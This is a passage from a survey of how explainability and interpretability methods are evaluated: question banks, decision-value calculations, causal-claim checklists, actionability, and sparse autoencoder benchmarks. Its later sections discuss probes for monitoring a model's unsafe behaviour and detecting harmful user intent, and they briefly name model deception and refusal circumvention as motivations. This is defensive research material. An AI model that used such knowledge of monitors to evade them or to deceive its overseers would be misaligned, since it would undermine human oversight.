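Chen and colleagues' workflow starts by turning a user's broad goal into a narrow use case. It gives less guidance on finding out what users want to ask, how much a right answer is worth to them, how strong a claim the evidence supports, or what people will do with the result. Four other proposals each focus on one of these questions. They differ mainly in what they require a researcher to write down.

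### Write down the user's question

In *Questioning the AI* (2020), Liao, Gruen and Miller treat an explanation as an answer to a question. They reviewed explanation methods, identified which questions each could answer, and added three kinds of question about the system in general. The table lists the nine categories in the resulting "question bank", with examples for the hospital's X-ray classifier.

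| Category | Example | Methods that might answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Which hospitals supplied the training X-rays? | Description of the data |
| Output | What should a doctor do with a probability of 0.6? | Description of the system |
| Performance | How often does it miss pneumonia? | Test results |
| How | What does it rely on overall? | Global feature importance, or rules that approximate the model |
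| Why | Why did it flag this patient? | Local feature attribution, local rules, similar cases |
| Why not | Why didn't it clear this patient? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What if | What would it output if the scanner mark were covered? | Chart of how the output changes with a feature |
| How to be that | What small change would make it clear this patient? | Counterfactual explanation |
| How to still be this | How much could the image change without affecting the output? | Local rules, similar cases |

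The hospital's question fits two categories. "Does the classifier use the scanner mark?" is a How question, which suggests ranking the features. "Would the output change if we covered the mark?" is a What if question, which suggests an experiment. The second wording leads more directly to a useful test, so the phrasing matters as well as the category.

Liao and colleagues used the bank in interviews with 20 designers at IBM, nearly all of whom worked on different AI products. The designers recalled or suggested 170 questions that users might ask, and the bank's nine categories covered 124 of them. Another 22 applied only to a particular product, such as a request to summarise an article. The remaining 24 concerned matters such as how the system changes over time, what a term means, and what happened to other people who used the system. The bank therefore missed about 16% of the questions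 that were not product-specific. But a question counted as covered if it fitted a category, even if no method could answer it well.

The interviews revealed several poor matches between methods and questions. When users ask why they got a surprising result, they often want to know why they didn't get the one they expected. Highlighted words show what contributed to the actual output, but may not explain why the model didn't produce the expected one. A designer of a tool for managing clothing stock complained that LIME might attribute poor predicted sales to a "boot cut" without answering the next question, "would it be different if it was a skinny cut?"

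Users who ask "why" may also be asking about something other than the model. Another designer worked on a tool that predicted late deliveries. Its users needed to know what would delay a delivery because the cause determined what to do next. Nothing would help if the weather was to blame, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. A feature attribution describes what affected the prediction, which may not be what is delaying the delivery.

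Liao and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's limits. They interviewed designers at one company instead of the people who use the products. The designers mentioned only three counterfactual questions, but few commercial products offered such explanations, and people may not ask for something they haven't seen. Preferences can also be a poor guide to usefulness. A team that followed the designers' preferences might have discarded confidence scores, its best simple baseline, because the designers repeatedly dismissed them as hard to act on. But Bansal and colleagues found that showing a model's confidence helped people about as much as explaining its answers.

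Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, turned the question bank into a procedure that uses people's questions to guide the choice of method, the design and the evaluation. They demonstrated it on a system for predicting adverse events in healthcare. The procedure can keep a team from answering questions that users don't have. But the table of methods lists only plausible matches, and a method that fits the question can still produce bad advice. For example, a counterfactual explanation showing that the credit applicant would have been approved after a cut in income is a correct answer to "How to be that?" but bad advice for the applicant.

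### Write down the decision and its payoffs

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure an explanation by how much it could improve a decision. They were partly responding to a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. A researcher who gets that result in an experiment doesn't know whether people used the explanation badly or had nothing to gain from it.

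Their approach requires a researcher to specify the possible actions, the facts that determine which action is best, the payoff from each action in each situation, and how often each situation occurs. The researcher then imagines an ideal decision-maker who knows all the relevant frequencies and always chooses the action with the highest average payoff. If *Z* is the explanation, the ideal decision-maker's average payoff is

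*R*(*Z*) = average over the possible explanations *z* of [ the highest average payoff of any action, given *z* ]

Without any information about the individual case, the best average payoff is *R*(∅), which comes from choosing the same action every time. The value of the information in the explanation is therefore

*R*(*Z*) − *R*(∅)

Suppose the X-ray classifier flags 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. Acting on a correct flag earns 1 point, acting on a wrong one loses 1, and ignoring a flag earns nothing. A hospital that acts on every flag earns 70 − 30 = 40 points, which is the most it can earn if it must treat all flags alike.

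Now suppose an explanation marks 20 of the flags as suspicious, and only 4 of those 20 are correct.

| Flags | Correct | Wrong | Points from acting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 marked | 4 | 16 | −12 | Ignore |
| 80 unmarked | 66 | 14 | 52 | Act |

By ignoring the marked flags, the hospital earns 52 points, so the explanation is worth 12.

If 14 of the 20 marked flags were correct, acting on them would earn 14 − 6 = 8 points. The hospital should then act on every flag, as it would have done without the explanation, so the explanation doesn't change its decision. Even a faithful explanation, one that marks exactly the X-rays on which the classifier relied on a scanner mark, can't help the hospital decide which flags to ignore if the marked flags are correct as often as the others. It might still matter to a developer who expects the scanners to change, because the developer has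 a different decision to make.

An explanation can also contain information that isn't strong enough to change the decision. If 12 of the 20 marked flags were correct, they would be less reliable than the rest, but acting on them would still earn 4 points, so the explanation would be worth nothing. If acting on a wrong flag lost 2 points instead of 1, the hospital would earn 70 − 60 = 10 points by acting on every flag and 58 − 44 = 14 by ignoring the marked ones, so the same explanation would be worth 4 points. When nobody knows the payoffs, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the explanation's value under a range of them.

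#### Why the ideal decision-maker needs no explanation

Guo and colleagues also prove something that sounds discouraging. If *X* is everything in the input and *Ŷ* is the model's output, then

*R*(*X*, *Ŷ*, *Z*) = *R*(*X*, *Ŷ*)

An ideal decision-maker who already has the input and the output gains nothing from the explanation, because a method calculates the explanation from those two things. The method can rearrange the information in them but can't add to it. An explanation can help people only because, in practice, no one extracts everything useful from the input on their own.

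They therefore take *R*(*X*) as the upper limit on what a person could achieve with an explanation, and *R*(*X*) − *R*(∅) as the total room for improvement. This total is the same for every explanation, so a researcher can calculate it before choosing one. If it is small, no explanation is likely to help much.

In the example, suppose an ideal reader of the full X-rays would earn 66 points. The room for improvement is then 66 − 40 = 26 points. The marks alone supply 12 of these, and the other 14 depend on someone extracting more information from the images.

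The hospital's staff may already know some of what the explanation would tell them. Suppose that without it they ignore 10 of the 20 suspicious flags, 2 of which are correct, and act on the rest. They earn 68 − 22 = 46 points, so the marks alone can add at most 6 more. If an experiment found that staff earned 49 points with the marks, the actual gain would be 3. The researcher would need to compare this gain with the possible 6 points to see that the staff had used half of the new information in the marks, and that better training or a better display might recover the rest.

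#### What the calculation found

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments in which people judged short texts with an AI's help. In one, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. The explanations contained a substantial amount of information that people hadn't already used, and accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with LIME heat maps and by 8 with similar examples. In the other, Bansal and colleagues' experiment with book and beer reviews, most of the explanations contained almost no information that people's own judgements didn't already reflect, and the effects on accuracy ranged from −2 to +1 points.

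Guo and colleagues argue that their analysis would have predicted the disappointing result if someone had run it beforehand. This is plausible, but they ran it after the results were known. To do better with little effort, they suggest testing people without explanations first, then choosing the explanations that would add most to what those people already do.

With the hotel reviews, even heat maps that highlighted random words raised people's accuracy by 7 points (95% confidence interval 3 to 10). Random highlighting contains no information about whether a review is fake, so people must have benefited in some other way, perhaps by following the AI more often because its answer came with something that looked like a reason. Better decisions therefore don't show that people used the content of the explanation, which is why Amarasinghe and colleagues included random explanations in their study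 of fraud analysts.

Guo and colleagues gave a medical example in which the decision was whether to perform a biopsy. They estimated the total room for improvement at about 25% of the payoff available without information about individual patients. Similar past cases were more informative than LIME or SHAP, but all the explanations fell far short of that total improvement. The "doctors" were a set of rules applied to radiology reports, so the example illustrates the method more than it tests the explanations.

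#### What a payoff leaves out

The calculation is difficult to apply to images because every X-ray is unique. An imaginary decision-maker who learned from a finite set of X-rays could memorise the right answer for each and seem perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar inputs and checking the results on separate data, but the outcome of the calculation then depends partly on how the inputs are grouped.

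An explanation can also help in ways that the value of its information doesn't capture. Suppose a hospital tells its doctors that the classifier is right 70% of the time. This statement is the same for every patient, so it can't distinguish between them and has a value of zero by the formula. Yet it might lead doctors to pay more attention to symptoms that the classifier can't see. Guo and colleagues raise this point themselves against measures that score only the information an explanation conveys by itself, such as the simulated users of Chen, Johnson and colleagues.

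Payoffs also don't measure faithfulness. The marks in the example are worth 12 points if they pick out the classifier's mistakes, even if they don't accurately reflect how it works. That may be acceptable to a doctor deciding about one patient, but not to a regulator who needs to know whether the classifier broke a rule. The 12 points also depend on the marked flags being correct 4 times in 20. That proportion could change without warning if the hospital replaced its scanners, and the calculation gives no reason to expect it to hold.

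### Write down the claim and what would establish it

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) address that weakness in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They argue that findings about a model often fail in new conditions because researchers claimed more than their evidence could establish. Their examples come from language models, but the reasoning applies to any model.

They ask researchers to name the estimand, the exact quantity that would answer the question if someone could calculate it perfectly. Researchers then decide what kind of evidence the estimand requires, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language model refuses harmful requests, and *h* is the set of numbers that make up the model's activations at one layer.

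- **Association:** Do the activations predict refusal? That is, does P(refusal | *h*) differ from P(refusal)? If so, the researcher can say that refusal is "decodable" from this layer.
- **Intervention:** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? That is, does P(refusal | do(*h* = *h*′)) differ from P(refusal), where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to *h*′? If so, the researcher can say that this change affects refusal under the conditions tested.
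- **Counterfactual:** A user has tricked the model into answering a particular harmful prompt. Would it have refused that prompt if the activations had been *h*′? A positive answer supports a claim about that prompt, but not about others.

Evidence at one level doesn't support a claim at a higher one. Suppose a model refuses all 50 prompts about weapons in a test set and answers all 50 about cooking. An activation that is high for weapons and low for cooking predicts refusal perfectly. But the activation might represent only the topic, while another part of the model determines whether it refuses, in which case changing the activation wouldn't affect refusals.

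#### More than one explanation can fit

Even evidence at the right level may leave several answers possible. Joshi and colleagues call an estimand identifiable if the evidence is enough to determine it. Otherwise, the evidence only narrows the possibilities to a set of explanations that the tests performed so far can't distinguish. Méloux and colleagues give an example in which two units could each produce the output. Switching off everything else still left three explanations possible.

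Names for a model's features raise the same problem. Suppose a researcher finds a feature that is active for 50 honest statements and inactive for 50 dishonest ones, and labels it "honesty". If all the honest statements are formal and all the dishonest ones are informal, "formality" fits the data equally well. Adding honest but informal statements would help to distinguish between the two labels, while adding more statements of the original kinds would not.

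Joshi and colleagues apply this reasoning to several common conclusions. If changing a set of components alters a model's behaviour, the researcher has found one way to control that behaviour, but hasn't shown that the model needs those components or that changing others wouldn't have the same effect. Likewise, a researcher who makes a model more polite by adding a pattern to its activations has shown that the pattern affects politeness. The pattern may not normally determine how polite the model is.

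Their checklist asks for the estimand, the level of the evidence, the level of the claim, the alternatives that remain, the conditions the researcher varied, and the scope of the result. For the scanner mark, the hospital could fill it in like this:

- **Estimand:** the average change in the pneumonia score when we swap the marks between X-rays.
- **Evidence and claim:** both interventional. We claim that the marks affect the score, not that they are the main thing the classifier uses.
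- **Alternative to rule out:** the classifier may react to the edges of the pasted patch. We will swap random patches of the same size and compare.
- **Varied:** left and right marks, and patients with and without pneumonia.
- **Scope:** this classifier and our present scanners.

This takes a few minutes and reveals an easily overlooked limit. The result applies only to the hospital's current scanners, so a new scanner would require another test.

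#### How often do papers claim too much?

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the internals of models, checking whether each claim was worded more strongly than the paper's method supported. This was true of 53.5% of the claims, or 47.0% after they reclassified cases that might be mere convention, such as writing "the circuit" for a circuit (a group of components that carries out a task) that the researchers had found. The rate was highest for papers that looked for circuits and lowest for applied work.

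These figures are rough because a language model did the main labelling, with some human checks. When seven models labelled the same claims separately, the share with overly strong wording ranged from 34% to 66%. Much depends on how words like "encodes" are classified. The pilot's instructions treated "the model encodes X" as a counterfactual claim, the strongest kind, but the checklist in the same paper gives it as an example of an association. If the people proposing the standard use the word in both ways, its readers probably do too. Joshi and colleagues say the study shows a lack of agreed vocabulary, not that the findings are wrong.

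Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, found a similar problem. None of the 10 papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions under which its evidence would support its causal claims. Many instead treated a good score on some metric as enough support for those claims. Two people who coded 30 papers also found no such sections. Lin and Liu want authors to state their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false.

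#### Is the standard too strict?

One objection is that models are easier to study than most things people reason about causally. A doctor can't give the same patient both the drug and the placebo at the same moment to see what would have happened otherwise, but a researcher can run the same prompt through the same model twice, with one change. Once the researcher has specified the change exactly, they can calculate the result for that prompt. Interpreting the change is still difficult, because an edit meant to remove "honesty" may also remove "formality". Joshi and colleagues themselves say it is an open question when such edits give true counterfactual answers.

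Another objection is that some methods work well enough without any guarantee. Joshi and colleagues accept this for exploration, but point out that edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone rephrases the question, and classifiers trained on activations can fail on new kinds of data. Researchers who know which assumption a result depends on can try to check it before relying on the result, but some of the mathematical guarantees assume kinds of variation in the data that may be hard to confirm for a large language model.

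A claim can also meet the standard without being worth making. For example, "Blacking out pixel 31,007 lowers the score by 0.0001" has a named estimand, rests on an intervention and is completely identified, but no radiologist needs to know it.

### Write down the action

Orgad and colleagues define research as actionable if its findings about a model inform decisions, outside interpretability research, that people would not have made otherwise. Research can be more or less actionable along two dimensions, concreteness and validation. Concreteness is how precisely the researchers describe the action, from "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how well they have shown that the action works.

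A finding about the hospital's classifier could score differently on each:

- "Scanner marks may matter for safety" is neither concrete nor validated.
- "Cover the bottom-left corner of every X-ray before classifying it" is concrete but not validated.
- The same instruction, with results showing that it reduces mistakes at a second hospital and does no harm at the first, is both.

Orgad and colleagues give an example from robotics. Agia and colleagues (2025) used influence functions to find demonstrations that made a robot's learning worse. They removed those demonstrations and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original training data. Bae and colleagues had shown that influence functions often predict poorly what retraining without an example would do. But the person training the robot cares whether the selected data produce a better robot, and an experiment can test that directly.

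Their checklist asks researchers to define a specific problem, identify who would act on the findings, propose concrete actions, try those actions, and do so in realistic settings. It ends with four tests of success:

- The method beats standard alternatives, such as changing the prompt or training the model further.
- The result holds for other models and conditions.
- The action has the intended effect without damaging other abilities.
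- The intended audience finds the explanation useful.

The comparison with standard alternatives is probably the most demanding. Researchers often compare an interpretability method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". The best of these methods may still perform worse than a tool from outside the field that needs fewer resources. The comparison also clarifies the requirement that people would not have acted as they did without the method. If the developer would have found the scanner mark anyway, the heat map deserves little credit for the repair.

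#### Why the gap persists

Practical tests are valuable, but researchers run few of them. Orgad and colleagues blame incentives. Journals and conferences accept papers on new methods without requiring an application, while reviewers may dismiss a successful application as "merely engineering". A researcher who spends a year applying a method with a hospital therefore does more work for less recognition.

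They also point to the lack of a clear signal of success. In most of machine learning, a new method must beat earlier ones on a benchmark, and the benchmarks have become more realistic over time. Interpretability researchers have no agreed test of this kind, so a method can remain popular without anyone discovering that it doesn't help. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who judged them insufficiently actionable.

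Users put little pressure on researchers to change this. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 52.9% said they had chosen a method because it was easy to use or well documented, and 47.1% because it was popular. Only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed the literature and found that 77% of the conference papers proposed a new method. Researchers gain by producing methods and users pick the convenient ones, so neither group has much reason to run a test that might show a method to be useless.

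Some obstacles would remain even with better incentives. Many methods require specialist knowledge and access to the model's internal numbers. A hospital that buys a classifier from a vendor may have neither.

#### Useful findings that change nothing

The definition doesn't fit inspections well. Suppose a developer checks a classifier for reliance on scanner marks, finds none, and releases it as planned. Nobody has acted differently, so it is unclear whether the check counts as actionable, yet it was worth doing because a different result would have stopped the release. Guo and colleagues' calculation handles this more naturally because it averages the value of an explanation over everything the explanation might have shown. In the example of the 100 flags, the explanation can therefore have value even though the hospital treats the 80 unmarked patients exactly as it would have without it.

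Early research is harder to judge by either standard. Orgad and colleagues mention a 2021 study that described part of a language model as a kind of memory. The study recommended no action, but later researchers built on it to edit facts stored in models. Orgad and colleagues say such work remains necessary, and they want actionability to be a common criterion but not a condition for every paper. There is a larger dispute about how far practical tasks should direct the field.

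### Check the metric against the task

All of these proposals eventually lead to experiments with people, which are slow and expensive. Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a compromise they call task-grounded objective evaluation. Researchers would continue to use automatic scores, but only after showing that a score predicts how well people do at a specific task. They would also test whether a property such as stability is relevant to each task, instead of assuming, as is usual, that it is desirable everywhere.

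The last step of Chen and colleagues' workflow includes a similar check. For the hospital, a team could calculate a comprehensiveness score for each of several heat-map methods, then test whether imaging staff were better at identifying the classifiers that rely on a scanner mark when they used the higher-scoring methods.

This is a proposal rather than a result, and it may be difficult to carry out. The team needs to measure a correlation across methods, so each method counts as only one observation, however many people test it. With six methods, a correlation of 0.7 between the score and people's success would not be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The team would need nine methods and, at 20 people per method, 180 participants to validate one score for one task. A study this large makes sense if many researchers will use the score afterwards, but not if the hospital wants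 to evaluate a single heat map.

A validated score could also stop predicting people's success once researchers begin to optimise it. Hsia and colleagues raised comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing a classifier's ordinary predictions or its explanations. If developers did something similar, the old correlation would no longer hold. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that automatic scores can't fully replace tests with people, so a team would have to repeat the human test from time to time, especially for a new method that scores unusually well.

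### Where the approaches disagree

The same explanation can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, as the two imaginary heat maps from the start of the hospital's story show. The pixel map is accurate about each pixel but almost blank over the scanner mark, while the edge map highlights the mark whatever the classifier has learned. Suppose the hospital must decide whether to reject a classifier that does rely on the mark.

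| Standard | Pixel map | Edge map |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | Fails: nobody asked about single pixels | Seems to pass: it looks like an answer to "Why?" |
| Value of its information for the decision | Little or none | None: it is the same for good and bad classifiers |
| Claim | Passes, for a claim about single pixels | Fails: it supports no claim about this classifier |
| Action | Fails: it prompts no useful action | May pass: staff cover the mark and find the fault |

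The edge map is more troubling because a team that recorded only what people did next could count it as a success, since it led them to a real fault. Orgad and colleagues require results to hold in other conditions, which could expose the mistake, but only if the team also tried the map on classifiers that ignore the mark. Joshi and colleagues' checklist would catch it sooner, because the team would have to say what the map is supposed to establish about this particular classifier.

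The pixel map fails in the opposite way. Its claim is true, so a researcher who checked only whether the evidence matched the claim would have no reason to reject it. The researcher can find the problem before recruiting participants by asking what the radiology department wanted to know, or what it would do with 50,176 tiny numbers.

Neither heat map is as good as covering the mark and recording how the output changes. The question bank could lead the hospital to this test if someone phrased the problem as a "What if" question. Guo and colleagues' formula can value the result of any test, whether or not it counts as an explanation. Orgad and colleagues' checklist goes further and requires a comparison with standard alternatives, so the hospital would have to try covering the mark before crediting a heat map.

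## Does the same gap appear in research on the internals of language models?

Researchers try to read a language model's internal calculations partly because a developer who worries that the model is deceiving people has nothing as visible and definite to cover as the hospital's scanner mark. Their most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder. They have no list of the concepts a model really uses, so they have mostly scored sparse autoencoders on quantities that a computer can measure, as the designers of heat maps did with theirs.

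### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number is hard to interpret because it may be high for several unrelated topics. One hypothesis is that each concept corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across all the numbers, and that the model uses many more directions than there are numbers in the list. This could work if only a few concepts matter for any one token.

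A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to recover those directions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic version. It turns the activations *x* into a longer list *z*, which shows how active each of its units is, and then tries to rebuild *x* from *z*:

*z* = max( 0, *W*(E) *x* + *b*(E) )

*x̂* = *W*(D) *z* + *b*(D)

Here *x̂* is the reconstruction, and the network learns the tables *W* and the lists *b* during training. Each column of *W*(D) is the direction that belongs to one unit. Training makes the following as small as possible:

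‖ *x* − *x̂* ‖² + λ × Σ *z*(*j*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the units' activity, weighted by λ. Researchers also fix the length of each unit's direction, because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the activities tiny and the directions very long.

The two terms stand in for "true" and "readable". If *x̂* is close to *x*, the units have kept most of what the activations contained. If only a few dozen of 65,000 units are active, a person has a short list to read, and researchers hope that each unit on it will have a single meaning. But neither term measures whether anyone can understand a unit, or whether the language model uses the concept the unit seems to represent. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with unlimited units could achieve perfect reconstruction with one active unit at a time and still reveal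 nothing useful, by assigning a separate unit to every possible list of activations.

A more common problem is feature absorption, in which the penalty distorts the meaning of a unit. Suppose the activations for a text about pigs combine a "mammal" direction and a "pig" direction, each with strength 1 and at right angles to the other. An autoencoder with one unit for each concept must activate both, for a penalty of 2λ. Another autoencoder can rebuild the same activations with a single unit that points halfway between the two directions, at a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the second autoencoder, whose separate "mammal" unit is active for dogs and whales but not for pigs. A developer who used that unit to search for texts about mammals would miss some and have no obvious way to find out why.

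Researchers also check how well the language model works when they replace its activations with the reconstruction:

loss recovered = ( *H*\* − *H*₀ ) / ( *H* − *H*₀ )

*H* is the model's normal error in predicting the next token, *H*\* is its error with the reconstruction, and *H*₀ is its error with the activations set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 10.0, the autoencoder recovers 95% of the loss, even though an increase of 0.4 on this scale means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by a third.

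*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how researchers at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders' scores for reconstruction and sparsity. They later concluded that they would have learned much faster by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and they did not know how to predict what a smaller reconstruction error would let anyone do with an autoencoder.

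### Readable units in untrained models

The units come without labels, so researchers usually show a language model some texts that activate a unit and ask it to describe what activates the unit. A language model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the unit, and the accuracy of these predictions is the unit's automated interpretability score. This is forward simulation with a language model, instead of a person, making the predictions.

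The score can be high even for a model that has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports this result for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. One likely reason is that random calculations preserve much of the information in the input words, as Méloux and colleagues found with probes. A unit could respond reliably to the word "river" in a network that has learned nothing about rivers, and its label would be readable and correct.

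Randomising the autoencoder's features instead of the language model gave a similar result. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports that in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random features did as well as trained autoencoders on automated interpretability, detecting concepts and editing a model's behaviour.

Averaging the score over all units can hide a different weakness. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noticed that the average ignores how often each unit is active. Suppose an autoencoder has 990 readable units, each active on one token in 1,000, and 10 unreadable units, each active on half of all tokens. Then 99% of its units are readable, but a typical token activates about one readable unit and five unreadable ones. Someone who looked up the active units would understand about a sixth of them. Smith and colleagues recommend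 also reporting an average that gives more weight to frequently active units.

### Detecting a known concept

Several groups tested whether autoencoders were useful by comparing them with simple baselines on tasks that people might want done. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used probing as its task. Developers can use probes to watch for signs of unsafe behaviour, and units with clear meanings should make good probes easier to train when examples are scarce or unreliable.

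They collected 113 datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences, and used the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model that Google released in 2024. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 units whose activity differed most between the two classes, then trained a classifier on those units. They compared these classifiers with five ordinary methods applied directly to the activations, including logistic regression, a simple linear model.

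The researchers imitated a practitioner choosing a method. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on one set of examples and measured its performance on another, once with autoencoder probes among the options and once without. In ordinary conditions, they picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and including these probes slightly lowered average performance. The autoencoders gave no meaningful advantage when training examples were few or one class was rare. When some training labels were wrong, or the test texts differed in kind from the training texts, the researchers compared autoencoder probes directly with logistic regression, which did better overall.

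One unit appeared to detect mentions of living rooms, with an AUC of 0.99 on English texts. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random positive example than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the researchers translated the texts into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, because the unit didn't respond to the French phrase at all. The unit tracked the English words, although a developer who relied on the label would have expected it to track the idea of a living room.

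Kantamneni and colleagues also showed how a weak baseline can create an apparent success. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes that used each unit's highest activity anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues made this change, the proportion of datasets on which their autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers gave those probes a good way to combine information from the whole text too, the autoencoder probes won on 8.7% of datasets.

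Smith and colleagues reported similar results in March 2025 for detecting users who wanted help causing harm. They expected a probe with only a few readable units to ignore superficial patterns in the training data and so work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 examples and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful.

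A linear probe on the activations had an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single autoencoder unit could not separate even the training examples. A probe using about 20 units did separate them, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

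They also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations. For the original autoencoders, this reduced the AUC by about 0.002 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The reconstruction had lost information that mattered mainly for the unfamiliar prompts.

One possible cause, according to Smith and colleagues, is that the model does not represent harmful intent as one concept or a simple combination of a few. In that case, even a perfect autoencoder would have no suitable units. The poor results would then not show that the autoencoder describes the model badly, but it would still not help a developer who needs to detect harmful requests. The team gave autoencoder research a lower priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere.

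### Steering a model

Researchers can also steer a model, changing what it writes by increasing a unit's activity while the model generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on two sizes of Gemma 2, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. The concepts came from the autoencoders' lists of labels, so each was supposed to have a unit.

A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings *a*, *b* and *c*:

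score = 3 / ( 1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c* )

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0, so a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the user's question scores 0. The researchers separately measured how well each method detected the concepts in text. The table shows averages over both models.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
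| Further training (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Autoencoder, unit chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, unit chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

LoRA trains a model further by adjusting a small number of extra parameters, which takes little computation. "Difference in means" takes the average activations for texts with a concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. It requires labelled examples but almost no computation, and it beat the autoencoders at both tasks.

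The last two rows suggest that bad labels caused much of the trouble with detection. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and used examples to find the best unit for each concept, the autoencoders' AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the score from counting words. Steering didn't improve, so a unit that recognises a concept well may still be a poor way to produce it.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) partly revised the steering result. Jørgensen and Hansen labelled units by comparing their activity with the tags people put on online forum posts, such as "baseball". They removed units that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output, then kept the 50 best matches from each forum. On several forums, steering with these units scored about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, though still below prompting. The units were also nearly as good as prompts at getting the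 chosen topic into the text, which supports the view that poor labels had made autoencoders look worse than they were.

The comparison with LoRA is less impressive than it sounds, because LoRA was scored on the original concepts and the forum tags were probably easier. Prompting also scored higher on the tags. Choosing the best matches shows that an autoencoder contains some units that steer well, but a user needs a unit for a particular concept. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see more value in it for research, as a way to check whether a unit's label is right.

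### Can benchmarks identify a better autoencoder?

Karvonen and colleagues tried to replace the usual scores with measures closer to what users want. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and scored them on eight metrics. One metric tests whether researchers can use an autoencoder's units to make a language model answer that Paris is in Japan while still answering that people there speak French. Another, spurious correlation removal, starts with a classifier that has learned to use gender to predict people's professions. The researchers switch off the units most associated with gender and measure how much the classifier's predictions of profession improve.

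They found that gains on the traditional scores did not reliably come with better practical performance. The clearest case was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which must rebuild the activations from smaller, nested groups of its units as well as from the full set. It did slightly worse than its rivals on the traditional scores, which measure how well an autoencoder combines sparsity with accurate reconstruction, but it was much better at keeping separate concepts in separate units, and this advantage grew with size.

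Kantamneni and colleagues found no clear progress on probing either. They compared eight types of autoencoder introduced since 2023, and the slight improvement in the newer ones was not statistically significant.

The newer metrics also have problems. Chanin, who helped develop *SAEBench*, audited six of them in 2026 and recommended abandoning two, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The second measures whether switching off the units for one category, such as a profession, leaves the other categories intact. When the tests switched off 500 units, both scores fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would imply that training made the autoencoders worse.

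Chanin tested the metrics on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. Because the features were known, Chanin could construct an ideal autoencoder whose units exactly matched the 4,096 most common ones. At its standard setting, spurious correlation removal ranked the ideal autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500 units switched off, better autoencoders tended to get lower scores, with a correlation of −0.64. Real language models may differ from the artificial data, but the metric is hard to trust on them when it penalises an ideal autoencoder in this simpler case.

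Chance also affected the results. When Chanin repeated one version of targeted probe perturbation on the same autoencoder with different random choices, the scores varied so much that a difference between two autoencoders would have to reach 0.083 to be meaningful, while the average score was only 0.094. Only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished four similar Matryoshka autoencoders, and 4 of those 7 were traditional measures of reconstruction. Researchers trying to make small improvements therefore get their clearest signal from reconstruction scores, which have the weakest connection to users' goals.

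The most reliable of the newer metrics was a form of probing based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets rather than the original 5. The audit also weakens part of the evidence for Matryoshka autoencoders, since they had done well on both discredited metrics. But they had also done well at probing, at the Paris test and at avoiding feature absorption.

### Finding what nobody was looking for

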